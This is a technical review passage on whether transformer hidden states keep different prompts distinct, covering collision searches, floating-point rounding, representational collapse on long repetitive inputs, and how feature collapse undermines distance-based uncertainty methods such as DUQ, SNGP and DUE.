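Von Strauss also extends the result about training to any optimiser whose steps never move a set of starting points with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. Von Strauss counts Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, among these. But the supporting argument uses the update formula for plain gradient descent, whereas Adam also rescales each component using past gradients. Von Strauss excludes clipping of weights or gradients and low-precision updates. Both are common in practice, so the result does not formally cover many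 real training runs. It does not formally cover ReLU either, although von Strauss expects a similar result with other mathematical tools.

### From hidden states to output probabilities

Different last-token states could still lead to the same prediction, because the model normalises them once more and then turns its scores into probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch a proof that different prompts almost surely give different probability distributions for the next token. They describe this as an immediate consequence of Nikolaou and colleagues' work, with the same caveats.

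The rest of the proof stays the same, so it only needs a setting of the weights that gives two prompts different final probabilities. It starts with a setting that separates their normalised states, then uses one state as the scoring weights for the first token in the vocabulary and the other as the scoring weights for the second. The two prompts then have different highest-scoring tokens, so their final probabilities differ.

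Hu and colleagues use this to study what a model's output reveals about hidden instructions. They used a system prompt (the instructions before the user's text) to tell a model to love a certain animal, then had it write sequences of numbers. In theory, with unlimited and unfiltered samples, no other system prompt would fit the numbers equally well, but that doesn't guarantee a reliable way to find the original. They could search only approximately, and in 18 of 20 runs their method produced a prompt that named the right animal but didn't match the original wording.

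*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses the same mathematics to study which states a prompt can produce. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its states while it runs. The paper argues that, almost surely, no prompt could produce the resulting states. This is plausible because prompts produce only finitely many points in a continuous space.

Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for transformers that process images or music. Their proof relies on an attention head for its separating settings, so it does not cover Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running state of fixed size. Mamba's basic operations are also analytic, so a similar proof may be possible with different separating settings.

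Even with such a proof, Mamba's states would still be hard to tell apart. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that sentence representations from Mamba-130M had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, or an angle of about 0.8°. Classifiers trained on the raw final state always predicted the most common class. The paper calls this complete representational collapse, but neither result shows that two sentences have exactly the same state.

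### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of web and other text, and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion for each model. Because computers round numbers, they counted two states as a collision if every coordinate matched within a small tolerance. They also used a distance of 10⁻⁶ as a guide. They found no collisions in any model at any layer. The table shows the smallest distance between the last-token states of any two prompts.

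| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest of these distances is about 1,000 times the threshold. For Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs were pieces of Python code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

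The final-layer figures are not consistent across the paper. A second table, which compares full-precision models with rounded ones, gives 1.274 for Llama, 1.136 for Mistral and 8.780 for Phi-4-mini. An appendix also reports 1.274 for one of Llama's closest pairs. The first table lists that number for Mistral, so someone may have copied a value into the wrong row, but the paper does not explain the difference. All the values are far above the threshold, so the finding of no collisions still holds, but Llama's smallest measured distance is uncertain by a factor of two.

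Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts, because the distances between the prompts' vectors grow with depth. Von Strauss found similar growth in Llama 3 and Qwen models but attributed it to the vectors becoming longer. If every vector doubles in length, all the distances double too, but the prompts are no easier to tell apart. After adjusting for length, von Strauss found that the smallest distances stayed roughly stable across layers and model sizes. These distances also showed no steady trend while a small GPT-2 was training. Von Strauss found no exact collisions in the full-precision models either.

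### Harder pairs

Random prompts differ in many ways, so Nikolaou and colleagues also tested pairs that seemed more likely to collide. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest to others, added each token in the vocabulary to them, one at a time, and compared the results. All the distances were again well above the threshold in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

The reported figure of more than 343 billion pairs per model fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives about 13 billion pairs in total. The two inputs in each pair also differ only in their last token, which is the easy case in the proof because a skip path carries that token's embedding directly to the final state.

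Another experiment tested the harder case, where prompts differ early but end in the same way. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to the end of each. The next word was always "dog", which could be predicted without the passage. Even so, no two prompts produced the same state in Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. The smallest distance between any two prompts' states was 0.046 in the first layer and 6.227 in the last for Llama, and 0.012 and 3.494 for Mistral.

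### What a sample can show

Finding no collisions in a search does not prove that none exist. GPT-2 has more than 10⁹⁶²⁷ possible pairs of prompts, so the 5 billion tested are a tiny fraction. If those pairs were independent random draws, finding no collisions would put the collision rate for similar text below about 6 in 10 billion, with 95% confidence. The actual bound is weaker because the same 100,000 prompts appear in many pairs. The bound is also of little use for unusual prompts. For example, a sample of web pages and code would probably miss a collision between a single token and the same token repeated, even in a model where that collision is certain.

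The smallest distance in a sample of prompts is only an upper limit on the separation margin for all prompts, because adding more prompts can lower the smallest distance but never raise it. The theorem shows only that the true margin is above zero in exact arithmetic, so it is still an open question whether the margin is large enough for any particular use.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) goes further and concludes that any system that stores, compresses or transmits hidden states has a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input. The theorem supports this for exact states. For compressed states, the conclusion holds only if the compression error is small enough relative to the distance between the states.

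## What do rounding and long prompts do to that guarantee?

The theorem that different prompts almost surely get different last-token states applies to exact real numbers. It does not cover the numbers a computer can store, which form a set of measure zero, and it gives no minimum distance between states. Rounding may therefore merge two states that differ in exact arithmetic.

### More prompts than states

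A long enough context makes collisions unavoidable. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 128,256 and can carry up to log₂ 128,256, or about 16.97 bits. Beyond about 3,860 tokens (65,536 / 16.97), there are more possible prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state whatever the weights. This is well below the roughly 128,000 tokens the model accepts. With 8 bits per number, the limit would be about 1,930 tokens.

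Collisions can also start earlier. If a model assigned prompts to the available states at random, two of them would probably collide at about half the limit, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

This count includes every possible sequence of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it carries fewer bits per token. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector for each passage until a frozen language model could reproduce the passage from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,866 bits, or roughly 3 bits per token. At that rate, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 21,000 tokens of typical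 prose.

However, the model used only about 7% of the bits in that vector. With random words, it extracted a similar amount, about 4,541 bits, but this covered only 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues optimised input vectors, so their results do not measure how much a last-token state holds. They do show that a model may be able to use far fewer bits than a vector can store.

The limit applies to a single state. Each added token adds 65,536 bits to the combined states at all positions but at most 17 bits to the prompt, so there are always enough possible combinations of states for every prompt to have a different one.

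### Sums that stop growing

Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, use rounding in computer addition to construct specific prompts that collide, which counting alone does not identify. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, represents every whole number up to 256 but only even numbers just above that. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it to 256, so the total stays at 256 however many times we add 1.

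Attention also adds up contributions from many positions, so rounding can hide a change in the number of tokens in the same way. For example, one prompt could be 384 copies of token A followed by 768 copies of token B, and another could be 383 copies of A followed by 769 of B. Park and colleagues prove that a transformer computing in bfloat16, whatever its weights, gives these two prompts identical states at every position except the one where they differ. In an 8-bit format with three fraction bits, runs of 24 and 48 tokens are enough.

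The transformer in the proof has no causal mask or position encoding, and it adds from left to right in a single number format. Language models have a causal mask and usually encode position, and many chips add in 32-bit precision even when they store the results in 16 bits. If all the arithmetic used 32 bits, such a collision would need about 75 million tokens. The proof therefore shows how rounding can cause a collision, but not that one happens in a working language model.

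Addition can also erase small differences in short prompts. Exact addition of a constant never merges numbers, but Park and colleagues prove that adding any nonzero constant in floating point merges some. In bfloat16, for example, 1 + 0.001 and 1 + 0.002 both give 1, because the next number the format can represent is about 1.008. Adding a position vector can lose information in this way, and so can a skip connection.

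### How far apart are states in practice?

Von Strauss measured the distances between last-token states in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion. The prompts came from 100,000 film reviews and web texts. The models ran in bfloat16, so the study's "full precision" is already 16-bit.

Von Strauss measured the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbor and reported the 1st percentile of those distances. This estimate is less sensitive to outliers than the true separation margin, but it overstates the distance between the closest pairs. Von Strauss also estimated the lower Lipschitz constant by dividing the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts have different tokens, and again reported the 1st percentile, this time over a random sample of 50,000 pairs.

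Once adjusted for the length of the states, which grows with depth, both measures were higher for Llama than for Qwen, and models in the same family had similar profiles.

As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the adjusted margin stayed fairly stable, but the lower Lipschitz constant fell, especially in larger models. Von Strauss interprets the drop to mean that models squeeze long prompts closer together. But the constant divides the distance between states by the number of positions where two prompts differ. Unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so that number is about 16 for short prompts and about 500 for long ones, and the constant would fall even if the distances did not change. Comparing prompts with a fixed number of changed tokens would show whether Von Strauss is right.

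Nikolaou and colleagues likewise found that the smallest distance between prompts in GPT-2 Small did not shrink as the prompts got longer. It rose at short lengths and then levelled off.

### Rounding the states

Rounding cannot merge two states if it moves each by less than half the distance between them. Von Strauss uses this to calculate a safe step size for rounding. A grid with step δ moves each of a state's d numbers by at most δ/2, and the whole state by at most √d · δ/2. No two states can merge if

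δ < m/√d,

where m is the separation margin. With 4,096 numbers and a margin of 1, any step below 1/64 is safe. The condition covers the worst case, and a coarser grid may also keep the states apart.

Von Strauss then rounded the stored states to 8 and 4 bits, scaling each layer by the largest number in any of its states. If that number is 100, the rounded values are about 0.8 apart at 8 bits and about 13 apart at 4 bits, so 4-bit rounding turns every number between roughly −6.7 and 6.7 into zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit rounding caused no collisions, while 4-bit rounding made 1,713 pairs of prompts collide, mostly in the deeper layers.

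Von Strauss reports that the safe-step condition held at 8 bits and failed at 4 bits in the layers with collisions. The estimated margin leaves out the closest 1% of prompts, so this agreement does not guarantee that 8-bit rounding is safe for every prompt.

The 4-bit test used a deliberately crude rounding method, in which one extreme value can make the grid too coarse for all the others. A separate scale for each coordinate would cause less distortion. But von Strauss rounded the states only after the model had finished running. The experiment did not test models that round their states as they run, which passes the errors on to later layers.

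### Rounding the weights

Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead and found no collisions, even at 4 bits. The table shows the smallest distance between final-layer states. INT8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

| Model | 32-bit weights | INT8 weights | FP4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

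They also found no collisions in two larger models with FP4 weights. The smallest final-layer distance was 8.759 in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 3.975 in Llama-3.1-70B.

This does not conflict with von Strauss's 4-bit collisions, because rounding weights has a different effect from rounding states. Rounding the weights produces a different model, which can still compute its states at higher precision, while rounding the states merges any that round to the same value. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 0.37. If we round this weight to 0.5, the inputs 1 and 1.2 give 0.5 and 0.6, which are still different. If we keep the weight and round the outputs to the nearest half, 0.37 and 0.444 both become 0.5.

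Rounded weights can still cause collisions, for instance if two tokens' embeddings round to the same vector.

Rounding weights to INT8 more than doubles the smallest distance in all three models, but rounding them to FP4 does so only in Phi-4-mini, so Nikolaou and colleagues' statement that rounding more than doubles this distance is too broad. The distances also aren't adjusted for the length of the states, so larger distances don't necessarily mean that rounding made the prompts easier to tell apart.

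### Why attention pulls states together

Attention averages vectors across positions, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 1, and each layer replaces a position's number with three quarters of itself plus a quarter of the other. The numbers become 0.25 and 0.75 after one layer and 0.375 and 0.625 after two, so the gap halves at every layer.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that the gap can close much faster, because attention weights depend on the states. As the states at different positions become more alike, so do the weights they use, and positions with identical weights get identical averages. Under certain limits on the model's parameters, each layer reduces the remaining differences to at most a constant times their cube. If the constant is 1, a difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125, then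 0.002, then 0.000000007. This is called rank collapse because the matrix with one row per position approaches a rank-one matrix whose rows are all the same.

The proof covers stacks of attention layers with nothing else between them. In a full transformer, skip connections can prevent the collapse by carrying each position's own vector forward. Dong and colleagues confirmed the importance of skip connections in experiments on standard transformers. MLPs can slow the collapse by stretching the remaining differences.

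Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in the collapse. According to *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026), later work found that layer normalisation may prevent the collapse, whereas attention with a causal mask still collapses without it.

Rank collapse makes the positions within one prompt alike, though two prompts can still collapse to different vectors. If every position in a prompt held the same vector, the states at all positions combined would hold no more information than a single state, so the limit of about 3,860 tokens would apply to them as a whole.

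### Long prompts that differ by one token

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a prompt with the same prompt plus a repeat of its last token. They proved that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows, which they call representational collapse.

For example, suppose a head weights all positions equally and reads each digit as a number. The average of n − 1 ones followed by a zero is (n − 1)/n. Adding a second zero at the end changes the average to (n − 1)/(n + 1). The gap is 0.08 for n = 10 and 0.001 for n = 1,000. The skip path does not help, because both prompts end in the same token. The averages always differ in exact arithmetic, but from n = 1,023 onwards both round to 1 in bfloat16.

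A trained head can concentrate on one position, but attention scores are bounded, so the share of attention any single position can get shrinks as the prompt grows. If one position's score exceeds each of the others by 5, its share is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 13% for 1,000 tokens and 0.15% for 100,000.

The proof assumes that the influence of position encodings fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for rotary encoding, which many current models use. They therefore also tested an untrained attention layer on random inputs, and the states converged with rotary encoding and with three alternatives.

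They then measured the effect in Google's Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the ones in a string of ones and compared its last-layer states with those for a string one digit longer. At around 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest the number format could represent. With random digits instead of ones, the states converged more slowly. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

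Barbero and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's most capable models, gave wrong answers. When they asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. In counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with the length of the input, and its most common answer was 100, which suggests that it was guessing rather than counting.

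Barbero and colleagues argue that early tokens have an advantage because their information can reach the final position by more routes. With three positions and two layers, the first token can reach the last position in three ways: moving there in the first layer, moving there in the second, or moving to the middle position in the first layer and the last position in the second. The last token has only one route, which is to stay where it is. From this they derive an upper limit on how strongly each token can influence the final state, treating the attention weights as fixed. An upper limit does not show that the actual influence is small, and a model can learn to favour recent tokens.

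A hint that the answer was not necessarily a one improved Gemini's answers considerably, so the model could still access the zero. The failure at 300 digits therefore does not show that the prompt's information was permanently lost.

Some forms of attention can reduce the convergence. If attention covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, as in some layers of Gemma 2, each token's share of the attention no longer shrinks as the prompt grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) tested a form of attention that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. In a test with one added token, the gap between the states fell towards zero with ordinary attention, but the sparse version kept a gap at lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

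### Do newer models still fail?

Models tested in 2026 still make mistakes on long, repetitive text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on copying strings made of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. All the models became less accurate as the strings got longer. In another test, each string was a short pattern repeated many times, with some symbols flipped at random. The models copied less accurately when fewer symbols were flipped, which made the strings more repetitive.

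*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 with reasoning off sometimes wrote too many, too few or none. Across all lengths, it gave 112 empty answers, 69 for strings of identical characters and none for random strings.

These failures fit representational collapse, but they have another possible explanation. A model can copy a string by searching the original for the last few characters it wrote and continuing from there. In a repetitive string, those characters occur in many places, so the model can continue from the wrong one even if its states are far enough apart to distinguish.

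*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared copying with counting. One model copied up to 420 repeated items exactly and counted up to 352. Another copied up to 448 but counted only up to 89. To copy both 447 and 448 items exactly, a model has to respond differently to the two lengths, so the second model could use a one-item difference at lengths where it could no longer count. Its counting errors therefore cannot all come from states that are too close to tell apart. The test could not determine whether the copying errors arose in reading the items, keeping track of position or deciding when to stop.

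## What does collapse do to uncertainty estimates, and what prevents it?

A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a truck as one or the other, often with high confidence. If the truck's features differ clearly from those of the training photographs, a program can detect the difference and refer the photograph to a person. But no check on those features will reveal the problem if the network gives the truck the same features as a dog.

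Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a scrawled digit might be a 4 or a 9, and more training examples will not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training examples, as when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shoe. Feature collapse mainly affects estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and check where they disagree, but five networks take five times as much computation as one. Single-pass methods run one network once and measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training data.

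### Measuring distance in feature space

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort's group introduced in 2020, gives each class a centre in feature space. It scores an input with a function like exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance to the nearest centre and ℓ is a length scale. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. The score is 1 at a centre, 0.61 one length scale away and 0.01 three length scales away.

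Two other methods, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, from Liu and colleagues) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation, from van Amersfoort and colleagues), put a Gaussian process on the features and use its variance as the uncertainty. With one training point, no noise and a starting variance of 1, the variance at a new input is 1 − r². Here r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) is the correlation between the two points, d is the distance between their features and ℓ is the length scale. The variance is 0 if the features are identical, 0.63 if they are one length scale apart and 0.9999 if they are three apart, so far from the training data it is close to its starting value.

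DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits a multivariate normal distribution to the training features of each class. The density at a feature vector z is

p(z) = Σ p(z | class c) · p(c),

where p(c) is the share of training examples in class c. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar. As Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, DDU uses this density only for epistemic uncertainty. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty from how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.

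Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022) restate the formal definition in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The uncertainty at a new input x* must be an increasing function of

E‖x* − x‖²,

the average squared distance from x* to the training inputs x. Liu and colleagues propose two conditions for this. The output layer must be distance-aware with respect to the features, and distances between features must reflect distances between inputs. A Gaussian process can meet the condition on the output layer, but feature collapse violates the condition on the features.

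Taken literally, the definition can require a model to be more certain where it has no data than where it has some. If the training data form two tight clusters, at −5 and 5, the average squared distance to the data is 50 from the middle of either cluster but only 25 from the empty point halfway between them. A Gaussian process with the kernel above avoids this problem because its uncertainty depends mainly on nearby training points.

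The output layer can also fail even when the features are good. To save computation, SNGP approximates its Gaussian process by a linear model with a fixed number of random features, so enough data from anywhere will determine all the model's coefficients precisely. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-dimensional dataset that had a gap in the middle. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was very high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low as it was near the data. DUE, which approximates the Gaussian process by a small set of representative points, kept its uncertainty high in the gap with both dataset sizes.

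### Confidence where there is no data

All of these methods use only the features. The network in the earlier example ignores the second of its two input numbers, so it gives (1, 1000) the same features as the ordinary input (1, 0). If (1, 0) is in the training data, the Gaussian process's variance is zero for both inputs.

The features do not have to be identical for this to happen. If an unfamiliar input lands a tenth of a length scale from a training point, the variance is about 0.01, which still indicates near certainty. A shorter length scale would raise the variance, but it would also raise it for new familiar inputs, unless these land even closer to the training features. The variance can therefore separate unfamiliar inputs from new familiar ones only if the unfamiliar ones land farther from the training features.

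Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an unconstrained network on two clusters of points, and it mapped a marked point from an unrelated area onto the training data. A Gaussian process on these features would be as confident about that point as about the training data. A second network, designed to preserve distances, kept the marked point away from both clusters.

Another of their experiments used two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. An ordinary classifier made confident predictions everywhere except along the boundary between the classes. A Gaussian process on an unconstrained network also made confident predictions far from the crescents. DUE, which uses a constrained network, made confident predictions only near the training points.

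### Ways to keep inputs apart

The usual remedy is to push the network towards being bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither shrinks nor stretches distances too much. DUQ does this with a two-sided gradient penalty. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, and the penalty grows with the squared difference between the gradient's size and a fixed target. This discourages both weak responses, which could merge inputs, and strong ones. The penalty is easy to implement but only encourages the property, and how well it works depends on its weight in the loss. It is also slow. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests, DUQ took 3.5 times as long to run as an ordinary network.

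SNGP, DUE and DDU use spectral normalisation instead. During training, this technique estimates the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a distance. If the value exceeds a chosen limit, the technique scales the matrix down. For example, if the value is 6 and the limit is 3, it halves all the weights.

Spectral normalisation alone cannot prevent collapse, because a matrix of zeros satisfies any limit on the norm and maps every input to the same output. The methods therefore combine it with skip connections, which carry the differences between inputs forward. As shown earlier, a residual layer cannot merge inputs if its branch multiplies all distances by less than 1. This approach adds little training time. An epoch took 107 seconds for DUE and 103 for an ordinary network.

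Reversible networks offer a stronger guarantee against collapse, but van Amersfoort and colleagues rejected them because they need much more memory and can be difficult to train.

### Did the constraint make the difference?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested these ideas on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. They checked whether the networks were more uncertain about SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen house number gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

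They tried two forms of deep kernel learning, SV-DKL and GPDNN, with and without the constraint. SV-DKL had an AUROC of 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498 without it, no better than guessing. GPDNN had 0.958 with the constraint and 0.876 without it. Adding the constraint makes GPDNN essentially the same method as DUE. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 93.6% and 95.7% in all four cases, so accuracy did not reveal the problem.

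But the constrained version was a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels, while the unconstrained version was VGG-19, an older design without skip connections. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of spectral normalisation from that of the architecture.

A second comparison used a Wide ResNet for every method:

| Method | Relative running time | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against SVHN |
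|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| SV-DKL with constraint | 2 | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |

The ordinary Wide ResNet, with no constraint and no Gaussian process, beat both unconstrained VGG-19 models. DUQ and SNGP improved on it by only 0.008, which is no more than the standard error of the ordinary network's score over five runs. DUE's gain of 0.026 is more convincing, but DUE changed the output layer as well as adding the constraint. Isolating the constraint's effect would require an unconstrained Wide ResNet with DUE's output layer, which neither comparison includes.

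DUE also did well on a medical task, predicting how much individual children would benefit from a treatment, using a dataset of about 750 entries from the Infant Health and Development Program. When van Amersfoort and colleagues set aside the 10% of cases about which DUE was most uncertain, its error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they set aside a random 10%. For an ensemble of five networks, the corresponding errors were 0.76 and 1.14. DUE's uncertainty estimates were useful here, but again there was no unconstrained version for comparison.

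More recent tests come closer to isolating the effect of the constraint. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) started with one small convolutional network and added spectral normalisation, then a skip connection. The network was trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the unfamiliar images were either the other five classes or house numbers. For an ensemble of output layers on this network's features, the two changes together raised the detection score for house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628, which is still poor. On another score, computed without class labels, house numbers still ranked as more familiar than the training classes.

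*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared estimated uncertainty with the actual extra error caused by limited data. The correlation with this error was 0.65 for SNGP's estimates and 0.38 for those of deep kernel learning without spectral normalisation. These two methods also have different output layers, but adding spectral normalisation to four other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 in each case.

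Even this does not show that preserving distances caused the improvement. Spectral normalisation also keeps the weights small, much like weight decay, so the uncertainty estimates may be better because the network overfits less.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The networks in these experiments do not fully meet the theory's conditions. For the CIFAR-10 test, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on each layer to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A residual branch with this limit can stretch distances by a factor of 3 or more, but the proof that a residual layer keeps inputs apart requires a factor below 1. The network they label bi-Lipschitz therefore has no guaranteed lower bound.

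The limit was 0.95 in the experiment with the crescents, so the proof does apply to those residual layers. But it guarantees only that each layer keeps at least 5% of the distance between two inputs, and that four layers together keep at least about six millionths. The good results in both experiments must come from how well the trained networks actually preserve distances, which can be far better than the guarantee.

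Batch normalisation can also stretch the distances between inputs. After training, it multiplies each channel by γ/√v, where γ is a learned scale and v is the channel's variance. If γ is 1 and v is 0.01, differences grow tenfold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found factors of up to about 12 in ordinary Wide ResNets, and 95% of the factors were above 1. SNGP limits stretching only in the convolutions, so batch normalisation can undo the limit. DUE constrains both, which bounds how far the whole network can stretch distances but does not stop it from shrinking them.

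The limit on the convolutions is approximate. For filters that cover more than one position, DUE estimates the largest singular value. This estimate can be too low, which lets the convolution stretch distances by more than the limit.

Downsampling is a more basic obstacle. The Wide ResNet reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 640 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues proved that no map to a lower-dimensional space can be bi-Lipschitz on the whole input space. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that downsampling breaks the condition and call this DUE's main limitation. The network could still preserve distances between realistic photographs, which occupy only a small part of the input space, but spectral normalisation does not guarantee this.

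Even a perfect guarantee would cover pixel distance, which is the wrong distance for many purposes. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted by one pixel, every pixel changes color but the picture looks the same. Changing only a few pixels, however, can turn a 3 into an 8. A network that preserved pixel distances exactly would treat the shifted stripes as very unfamiliar and could miss the altered digit.

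Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid this problem in their definition by measuring the distance between inputs according to their meaning. But spectral normalisation limits changes in ordinary distance, which doesn't account for meaning. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that distances between raw images mean little, which is why they put the Gaussian process on learned features. Those features have to discard some pixel differences to be useful, so the constraint can only be a compromise.

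### Joining the raw input to the features

There is a simple way to rule out collisions completely, which is to attach the input itself to the features. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, uses the combined vector φ(x) = [f(x), x], where f(x) is the output of a network with spectral normalisation. The squared distance between two such vectors is

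‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖x − x′‖².

This squared distance is never less than ‖x − x′‖², so different inputs always have different features, even if f gives every input the same output. The paper attributes the bi-Lipschitz property to spectral normalisation, but this design needs spectral normalisation only for the upper bound.

The paper then derives a minimum for the epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. Let d be the distance from a new input to the nearest training input, and R the length of the longest feature vector in the training set. If d is at least R, the uncertainty is at least

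λ(d − R)²,

where λ is a positive number that depends on the trained output layer. (The general formula multiplies d by the lower Lipschitz constant, which is 1 here.) With R = 10 and λ = 0.01, the uncertainty is at least 4 at a distance of 30 and at least 100 at a distance of 110. For inputs closer than 10, the formula guarantees nothing, and many unfamiliar inputs may lie in that range.

The researchers tested the design on KuaiRec, a dataset for predicting how much of a short video someone will watch. Compared with spectral normalisation alone, adding the raw input reduced the negative log-likelihood from 1.404 to 1.372 (lower is better). The calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.017 to 0.012. The network needed only 2–3% more parameters.

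This test used ordinary test data, so it did not measure how well the model detects unfamiliar inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that test likelihood cannot reveal feature collapse, because it depends only on familiar data. Some of the gain is probably unrelated to uncertainty, because a version of the model that does not estimate epistemic uncertainty also improved, from 1.405 to 1.394. The raw input therefore seems to supply information that the constrained network lost.

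In a separate check on WeChat data, epistemic uncertainty was highest for users with fewer than 20 recorded interactions and fell steadily as their history grew. This is how the estimate should behave, though the check did not isolate the effect of the raw input.

For photographs, attaching the raw pixels would prevent exact collisions but bring back the problem with pixel distances. The shifted stripes would again be far from the original in pixel distance.

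### Reading the earlier layers

Retraining a network with a constraint is often impractical, especially if someone else trained it. Jimenez and Katzfuss instead read the features from earlier layers, where the network may not yet have merged the inputs. This can only recover differences that those layers preserve.

The deep Vecchia ensemble predicts numerical values. It runs the training data through an existing network and stores the representations at every hidden layer. For a new input, it finds the most similar training examples at each layer and passes their values to a separate Gaussian process for that layer, which returns a prediction and a variance. Using only the nearest neighbours, known as the Vecchia approximation, keeps the computation manageable.

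The ensemble then combines the layers by

1/σ² = Σ βₖ/σₖ²  and  μ = σ² Σ βₖμₖ/σₖ²,

where μₖ and σₖ² are layer k's prediction and variance, and the weights βₖ add up to 1. Suppose an early layer predicts 10 with a variance of 1, a late layer predicts 20 with a variance of 9, and both have a weight of ½. The combined prediction is 11, with a variance of 1.8, so it stays close to that of the more certain layer.

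Jimenez and Katzfuss argue that this handles collapsed layers automatically. If a layer merges training inputs with different values, its Gaussian process has to treat the differences as noise, which raises its variance and reduces its influence. In their example, which uses points on an S-shaped surface, the network's first layer separated two groups of points that had collided by the last layer. Using all the layers reduced the mean squared error from 0.065 to 0.018.

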